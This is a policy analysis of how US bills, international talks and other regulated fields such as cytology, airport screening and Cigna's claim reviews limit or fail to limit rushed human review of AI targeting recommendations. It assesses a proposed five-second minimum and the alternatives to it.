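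| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | The Pentagon sorts AI capabilities by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to life | It could demand longer reviews for systems that recommend people |
| Elissa Slotkin | AI-enabled systems that use force make no more errors than trained human operators | The test is of the system's error rate, whatever the length of a review |
| Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton | The Pentagon studies when AI improves or degrades human performance | The results could show how much time reviewers need |

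Schiff's requirement is the hardest to reconcile with the male-voice check in Gaza. A rule about what the reviewer must work out can imply a minimum review time without stating one, although an army could still comply on paper by having the reviewer tick a box marked "lawful".

Slotkin's approach would at least require the Pentagon to measure how often its own people are wrong. But even if people and the software had equal error rates, that would be a weak reason for a short review, because an analyst who properly checked the software's recommendations might make fewer errors than either would alone.

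Just Security asks how much time, information and independence operators need, and whether they can exercise judgement if they must validate hundreds of recommendations quickly. An analyst with 300 recommendations to review in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each if they took no breaks. All of the bills would apparently let a commander assign that workload, as long as the analyst kept the authority to reject recommendations.

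### The defence authorization bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so members often add their own proposals to it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Kelly added a provision on human authority to the Senate's version for 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 covers policy on autonomous weapons and on acquiring AI capabilities, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text combines the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". Much of it comes from the bill by Coons and Reed. The committee's text would require ways to supervise and stop a system, adequate monitoring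 data for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These requirements would define "appropriate" more specifically, and they would be harder to withdraw in a statute than in a Pentagon directive. But they still mainly cover what a system must let people do. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A weapons-testing office independent of the developers would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

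The House provision, section 1524, deals more directly with recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including target development and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls this a "big change". He argues that many people with different expertise check one another's work in traditional planning, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its answer.

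The House wording would cover the analyst's review as well as the missile. But it would leave the Pentagon to write the guidelines, which could require a certain amount of time for each kind of target or simply repeat that people must exercise appropriate judgement.

None of these provisions was law on 9 December 2026. The full House had passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate's had come out of committee in June. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both. The House text of the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was a newly introduced bill, not yet numbered. The headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests some disagreements remained. Both chambers have to pass the same text and send it to the president before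 it can become law.

The wording from June and July therefore shows what each chamber wanted, but the Pentagon may not have to follow it, because negotiators can drop whole provisions. *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that they removed measures to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely and to share more intelligence.

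### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main treaty talks on autonomous weapons have run for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the convention's group of government experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. As in the Pentagon's directive, the limit on duration applies to the weapon's operation, not to human review.

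The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The review conference in November was the obvious chance to begin formal negotiations, but the convention's 128 member states couldn't agree to do so (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

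*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that work on the text will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether to make it binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block that step too.

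Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to Lavender, because an officer approved each name. If a treaty restricts only systems that act without a person, an army has an incentive to avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything in a few seconds.

States could prevent this by defining how much a person must do before an approval counts as intervention. The definition might require that the person has evidence from outside the system and is free to reject the target. States would then have to discuss time, at least indirectly. Without such a definition, the most heavily automated systems that still include a human could face fewer restrictions than a missile that attacks one carefully chosen type of radar on its own.

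### Summit declarations and national policies

Other international texts cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems, but they aren't binding. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024. The United States launched a separate political declaration in 2023 for other countries to join.

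Individual militaries' policies use similar language. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and Britain set out its approach in 2022. Israel's targeting directives aren't public, so the public knows their content only from the military's description.

| Text or policy | What it asks of people | Time for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action | Oversee the use of AI | Recognises that people have limited time and capacity, but sets no minimum |
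| Seoul blueprint | Maintain appropriate human involvement | No minimum |
| US-led declaration | Train users to make informed judgements and reduce automation bias | No minimum |
| British policy | Keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | No minimum |
| NATO principles | Use AI with appropriate judgement and care, and be able to switch it off | No minimum |
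| Israeli directives, as the military describes them | Examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful | No published minimum |

The Hague text comes closest to acknowledging the problem, because human oversight means little if reviewers have no time, but its signatories didn't commit to giving reviewers more time or fewer targets. Support for the summits has also weakened. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

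Israel's written rule is the most demanding in the table, but the practice the officers described fell far short of it. This gap is a reason to doubt that better wording would be enough without records that someone outside the unit can inspect.

The UN General Assembly began a separate discussion of military AI in December 2024 with a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. The 2026 talks in Geneva were informal exchanges of views, so they could draw governments' attention to decision-support systems but couldn't produce rules for them.

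### What do the Red Cross and campaign groups want?

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration and area, and human supervisors who can intervene in time. It is less restrictive about decision-support systems, asking mainly that people make the legal judgements and have enough time for them.

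Human Rights Watch also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, it relies on the duties armies already have, arguing, for example, that time pressure the attacker created is no excuse. Its approach could be enforced under existing law without waiting for the treaty talks in Geneva, but somebody would have to judge after each attack whether the reviewers had enough time.

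Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, goes further and calls for a halt to AI target recommendations. A halt would avoid the difficult question of how many minutes are enough. It would also prevent armies from gradually shortening their reviews as they come to trust the software, which B. said happened in Gaza.

Governments would first have to define a recommendation. Lavender's list of names is clearly one, and Maven's yellow box around a tank probably is too. It is less clear whether a search tool's results count when an analyst asks for everything the military knows about a suspect. A ban on software that proposes people as targets would be easier to justify than a ban on all target recognition, because a reviewer can often recognize a tank by sight but can't tell by sight that a man belongs to an armed group.

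A broad halt could also lead to more civilian deaths if the software is more accurate than the analysts who would replace it. The evidence from Gaza and Somalia is too poor to show whether it is. Outsiders would also find violations hard to detect, since the US military itself could not tell whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Even a ban would therefore depend on the kind of records that Kelly's bill would require.

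Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also appears to be paying more attention to decision-support systems. In a statement that Løvold quotes, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, criticised the outcome in Geneva and mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle" along with autonomous weapons.

### Why do governments prefer flexible wording?

The main reason is that the right amount of human judgement varies. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Britain's phrase "context-appropriate" expresses the same idea. Both countries have a point, because a rule that required ten minutes for every target would have forbidden the Patriot crew in Kuwait to defend themselves. A minimum short enough for that crew would be nearly useless when the target is a man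 asleep at home.

Governments also expect the technology to improve. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions in time as the systems get better. A review time written into a statute could outlast the software it was meant for. Better software could also justify longer reviews, because if the remaining errors are fewer and harder to spot, a reviewer may need more time to find each one.

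A state may also fear that a fixed minimum would slow down its own forces while an enemy ignored it. This worry is strongest for missile defence and other fast exchanges, and much weaker for stationary targets, because spending a few extra minutes on a target list weeks before an attack gives the enemy no obvious advantage.

Vague language also makes agreement easier. States that disagree about how much control people need can all sign a text that calls for an "appropriate" amount, and each can claim its existing practice complies. This has probably helped the summits produce any declarations at all, but it means a signature is little evidence of how a country's analysts work.

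These are reasons not to set one required review time for every weapon and every war. They don't rule out a stricter standard for one kind of target or one campaign. The United States did something similar with its near-certainty rule for Somalia, but that rule was a policy rather than a law, so the Trump administration was able to relax it without asking Congress.

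## Would a minimum review time work?

A legislature could avoid the argument over what "appropriate" judgement means by requiring a minimum number of seconds for review. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed a five-second minimum in 2026. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, she argues that at least this much time should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. She wants Congress to act soon, but none of the bills now before it sets a minimum time.

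The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or "platforms", such as ships and vehicles, when the attack isn't time-critical, but commanders could waive it when operations required. It would exclude systems that stop incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which defend vehicles against rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. Viteznik describes the five seconds as a minimum, and commanders could require more time where many civilians are nearby or where the type of target is easy to mistake.

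As worded, this is a minimum process time, because the clock starts at the recommendation and stops at the attack. An attack on a man who had been on a list for three weeks would meet the requirement even if nobody had opened his file. Viteznik clearly wants people to spend the five seconds thinking, so a bill would need to start the clock when a reviewer opens the file and stop it at the approval.

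Her own example shows how little a reviewer can do in five seconds. A naval officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat approaching an aircraft carrier, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal really came from that boat, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. With five seconds, the officer might notice that something looked odd, but still couldn't answer either question.

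### Where do the five seconds come from?

Viteznik relies on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car and of soldiers telling friend from foe. She takes the driver studies to suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. She takes the soldier studies to suggest that delays of around ten seconds have real disadvantages. Five seconds is within the three-to-seven-second range and well below ten.

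The driving figures resemble those of a laboratory experiment from Delft. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, each 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

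| What participants had to judge | When more viewing time stopped clearly helping |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where each car was | 12 seconds |
| How fast each car was going, relative to their own | Still improving at 20 seconds |

So the time people need depends heavily on what they have to work out, even when everything is visible on one screen. In five seconds, participants could not count six cars as well as they could with a longer look. These figures cover only the time spent looking. Participants could then take as long as they liked to place the cars, whereas a reviewer under Viteznik's rule would have to both look and decide within five seconds.

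Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment mainly tested perception, the lowest of three levels of awareness, below understanding what one sees and predicting what will happen next. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as drivers who had been in control throughout. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review published by the British government, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies, with longer times for more complex tasks.

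Awareness of a scene doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added a stationary car to some clips and asked 32 people whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Their accuracy in rebuilding the scene correlated only weakly to moderately with choosing correctly.

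The ten-second figure seems to come from a Canadian military study, where it was the delay in a map's information, not the time people had to think. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers played an infantry soldier in a simulation and were told to shoot only at enemies. They could consult a hand-held map showing where friendly soldiers were. When the map was ten seconds out of date, they shot at friendly soldiers significantly more often, and warning them about the delay made no difference.

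This shows the danger of old data. A reviewer who looks at a live picture for ten seconds isn't relying on old data, so the study gives no reason to keep reviews under ten seconds. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", though earlier military exercises had used it as a goal for updating such maps. They planned to test shorter and longer delays.

The larger difficulty is that verifying a person's status is harder than noticing a car. A driver already knows what a car looks like and why to avoid hitting one. An analyst deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group may have to read messages, compare phone records and find out who was carrying the phone. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the analyst could read about twenty words in five seconds.

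### Why is the floor shorter than the reviews in Gaza?

Viteznik's five-second minimum is a quarter of the twenty seconds that critics of the Israeli military consider far too short. She could reply that the two times are for different tasks. Her minimum is meant to give an operator a chance to notice what a weapon is about to do and stop it, while the officer in Gaza took twenty seconds to accept that a man was a militant.

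A few seconds can be valuable for the first of these tasks. Lu, Coster and de Winter mention a 1988 study in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second each. They detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers, compared with 98 per cent when they could look as long as they wanted. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30 and 74 per cent. An operator who glances at a picture may likewise notice a school bus where the software reported a missile launcher, but the picture won't show whether a man is a militant or a militant's brother.

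The proposed five-second minimum is therefore poorly matched to the decisions it covers. It exempts many of the fastest decisions, in which five seconds might be a large part of the time available, and applies mainly to slower ones, in which five seconds is far too little. The rule would probably help most in the naval officer's case, which falls between the two, unless the commander had waived it.

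A low legal minimum could also make short reviews look respectable. If the minimum were five seconds, an army that reviewed each target for twenty seconds could say it spent four times as long as the law required. Article 57 would still oblige it to take all feasible precautions, but it would be much easier to explain to the press that it had exceeded the minimum than that it had met this broader duty.

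### How do other fields limit the speed of checking?

American medical laboratories have long had to limit how many slides a cytology screener examines. Screeners look at cells under a microscope for signs of cancer, most familiarly in cervical smears. Nearly every slide is normal, so a tired or hurried screener can easily miss an abnormal one. Section 493.1274 of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least an eight-hour workday.

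eight hours ÷ 100 slides = 4.8 minutes per slide

The 4.8 minutes is an average, so a screener can spend one minute on an easy slide and ten on a difficult one. The rule also lowers the limit for people who examine slides for only part of the day, so someone who spends four hours on slides may examine 50.

This adjustment would matter a great deal in targeting. The Israeli officer B. said he reviewed dozens of people a day, so a simple cap of 100 a day wouldn't have affected him. But if he spent twenty minutes a day reviewing them, the adjusted cap would have let him approve only four people.

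The regulation combines the cap with other safeguards. Its limit of 100 slides is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. A supervisor sets a lower maximum for each screener if necessary, based partly on that person's mistakes, and reassesses it at least every six months. Another qualified person re-examines at least 10 per cent of the cervical cases that screeners judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. A supervisor confirms every cervical slide that a screener considers abnormal. The laboratory must record how many slides each person examined and how many hours it took.

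Regulators have adjusted the limit for different places and machines. In the table, "imager" means a device that helps the screener examine the slide. The New York figure comes from *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a draft standard from the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory. The figures for the two imagers come from CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

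| Limit | Slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| New York draft, gynaecological slides | 80 | 6 minutes |
| Federal limit | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| FocalPoint imager | 170 | 2.8 minutes |
| ThinPrep imager | 200 | 2.4 minutes |

Software may not give reviewers more time per case. When imagers took over part of the search, regulators let each person handle up to twice as many slides. That may be reasonable if the machine directs the screener to the right cells. An army could make the same argument for an AI system that summarises a man's file, but it would need to show that reviewers who read the summary catch as many errors as those who read the file.

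The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review. They must then stop reviewing for at least ten minutes. The rule applies only when bags arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and it doesn't set a review time for each bag. It guards against fatigue but wouldn't prevent a twenty-second review at the start of a shift.

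The 20-minute limit also shows that a number can stay in force without much evidence behind it. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no clear empirical basis for it. They tested airport screeners on a simulated 60-minute task, with and without breaks, and performance didn't fall in either group. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a later four-month study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, looked at longer sessions in real operations. CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, concludes in its newsletter *Science Security* (2023) that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades.

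Lawmakers adopted the limit as a precaution, and researchers tested it afterwards. An army could likewise set a cautious minimum review time, then adjust it after measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. The laboratory rule would be the better model, though, because it bases each person's limit on their own mistakes.

### What happened when an insurer's reviews took 1.2 seconds?

Review times at the American health insurer Cigna revealed that its doctors were barely checking the claims they rejected. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

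Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna covered the test or treatment. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time". According to a company spreadsheet, another doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year.

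At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 claims take about 40 hours to review. Even at three minutes each, they would have taken Dopke 6,050 hours, more than four times the number of hours in two months. It is clear from these figures, without any information about the patients, that no real review took place.

One of the claims Dopke refused came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. His own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the test found one. Cigna still refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision, saying van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the two doctors seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

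Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Its later statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, says that the system only matches codes, uses no AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims the system handles. It also says that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that a doctor can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with a corrected code.

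These are good reasons to think that the harm was limited, but not that the doctors reviewed claims carefully. The 94 per cent are claims that the company paid, which needed no medical review. The doctors were supposed to review the refusals, and a low refusal rate doesn't show how carefully they did so. The right to appeal helps only those who use it, and Cigna itself expected about 5 per cent of people to appeal. Unlike Cigna's customers, a man wrongly listed as a target has no right to appeal.

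The Maryland Insurance Administration reacted to the speed of the reviews by telling ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A lawsuit followed in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes its central question as whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. Cigna (2023) responded within days by repeating that its software was neither AI nor an algorithm. But a doctor who doesn't open the file isn't reviewing it, however simple the software is.

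A later ProPublica report shows how measuring time can make reviews worse. Cigna recorded how long its doctors took on cases, and managers used the figures to make them work faster. By early 2022 the company had dashboards that listed a "handle time" for each kind of case. Doctors had four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Some told a colleague that they couldn't do the cases in four minutes "if you want to do a good job".

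### Waiting is not the same as thinking

The simplest objection to a minimum review time is that it can't make a reviewer think. If the "approve" button is disabled for five minutes, a reviewer can wait without reading the file and then press it. The reviewer could also open fifty files at once, let the timers run together, and approve all fifty people as targets after five minutes. That would average six seconds per person, although each file would record the required five minutes.

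A rule allowing each person only one open file at a time can deal with the second problem. The first is harder, but a timer removes one reason for carelessness, because reviewers who have to wait anyway can't finish sooner by skipping the evidence. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people given more time rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions, which gives this some support. But a timer would not have improved the male-voice check in Gaza.

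Reviewers may also come to treat the minimum as the normal time. The cytology regulation's ban on using its cap as a target suggests that its drafters foresaw this, and Cigna's handle times show how readily managers adopt such figures. Viteznik points out that commanders remain free to ask for more time, but doing so would slow their own output. A better safeguard is to check the distribution of review times. If the minimum is five minutes and nine out of ten reviews end within seconds of that mark, reviewers are probably just waiting for the button to become available.

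Viteznik is right to exclude defence against incoming missiles, which can't wait. But the software's own classification may determine whether the exclusion applies, so the error that a delay is meant to catch could remove the delay. The Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft that their computer had labelled as a missile. Viteznik uses this case to argue for a minimum review time, but under her rule that label would presumably have exempted the engagement. She says the crew had less than ten seconds, while the British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute.

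An exemption would be safer if it depended on facts that the classification can't change. For example, a tank-mounted system that can only hit objects a few metres away poses little danger to airliners, so it could be exempt at all times. For a long-range system like Patriot, the army could suspend the minimum only while an attack is under way or likely.

### Could an enemy exploit the delay?

Viteznik accepts that her five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that attack at machine speed. But she argues that American systems already face delays from slow communications and old data, and that even fast systems such as Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

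The first reply isn't very convincing, because a force that already loses ten seconds to bad communications may be more eager to avoid losing another five. The second is stronger, because if operators already have two or three seconds, the minimum adds only another two or three, and commanders could waive it where even that was too much.

For planned attacks, the objection is weak. Suppose an army required ten minutes of review for every name on a list of 37,000. With 100 reviewers always on duty, this would take about two and a half days. An enemy that skipped review would gain those days only if the army had nothing else to attack in the meantime, and the army could review the most urgent names first.

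Waivers are a bigger problem than the delay itself. If any operational commander can waive the minimum review time whenever that seems useful, it will apply only when nobody minds the delay. A waiver would do less damage if it covered only a particular kind of target, expired after a few days, and required the commander to record what the army would lose by waiting. If the army kept renewing the waiver, there would at least be a record of it.

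### Would another rule work better?

Two invented cases help to compare the alternatives. In the first, an alleged junior militant has been on a list for three weeks, and the army plans to bomb the house where he lives with his family. In the second, a drone crew has just spotted a rocket launcher on a country road, and it will probably disappear into a tunnel in two minutes.

| Rule | The house | The launcher |
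|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Makes almost no difference | Delays the attack by up to five seconds, unless a commander waives it |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | An average of 4.8 minutes at the cytology rate | No delay unless the reviewer has reached the limit |
| Time scaled to risk and urgency | Perhaps 30 minutes | Perhaps 30 seconds |
| Required evidence | No approval until someone has established what the man does and who else is at home | Live video of the launcher and its surroundings |
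| Second reviewer | Another analyst works from different evidence | Another crew member watches the same video |
| Logged review time | An auditor can spot a twenty-second approval | An auditor can see why the review was short |

A cap on targets per reviewer has the advantage of limiting the whole workload. Commanders who want more targets have to assign more reviewers and can't just tell the existing ones to hurry. But a cap set at the cytology rate would still let 20 reviewers handle 2,000 targets a day, twice the number the United States struck on the first day in Iran. A cap also doesn't control how reviewers divide their time, so they could rush through the men in houses and linger over the radar stations.

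Setting review time by the risk to civilians addresses this. Suppose an army has 1,000 targets, of which 100 are people at home and 900 are isolated military sites. If reviewers spend 30 minutes on each person and two minutes on each site, they need 80 hours, the same as if they spent 4.8 minutes on every target. The rule would take no more time than the cap and would put most of the effort into the targets where a mistake is most likely to kill a family.

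The difficult targets are both risky and urgent, such as a senior commander who is about to leave a crowded building. If urgency automatically shortened the review, the army would check least carefully where an error could do the most damage. It would be better to keep the longer time as the default and let only a senior officer reduce it, with written reasons. Staff will also be tempted to call every target urgent, so it would help to check when the name first appeared.

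Requiring evidence seems to me the best single rule for the house, because it sets what the review must achieve rather than how long it must last. The reviewer might have to attach one source the software hadn't used, recent evidence of who carries the phone, a description of what the man does for the group, and a current estimate of who is in the building. This could take ten minutes or two days. An attached document is also harder to fake than a ticked box, because an auditor can open it.

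People under pressure can still relax such a rule, as reportedly happened with the Israeli military's requirement for human-derived intelligence behind each Lavender prediction. A commander who shortens a checklist should therefore have to say so and explain why, just as with a minimum time. The checklist for the launcher can be short. The crew needs to confirm that the target is a launcher, that it isn't one of their own, and that no civilians are close by, and they can do all of this while watching it.

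A second reviewer roughly doubles the work. Laboratories limit the extra work by having a supervisor confirm every abnormal cervical slide but only a sample of the normal ones. The equivalent in targeting would be to check every approval, because approvals lead to deaths, but only a sample of rejections. For the house, the second analyst should work from different evidence. For the launcher, a second person can watch the video at the same time as the first, so the check adds little time.

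Logging review times is the easiest of these measures and doesn't delay either attack. The software already records when a reviewer opens a file and when they press "approve". The log can't prove that a long review was careful, since the reviewer may have been away from the screen, but it can show that thousands of very short reviews were not, as happened at Cigna. To keep the log from being used to rate reviewers, the army could give it to an inspector outside the targeting unit and withhold individual times from the officers who set daily quotas.

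The log would also need to record how long the army had known about the target, since a thirty-second review might be reasonable for a launcher that appeared a minute ago but not for a name that had been on the list for three weeks.
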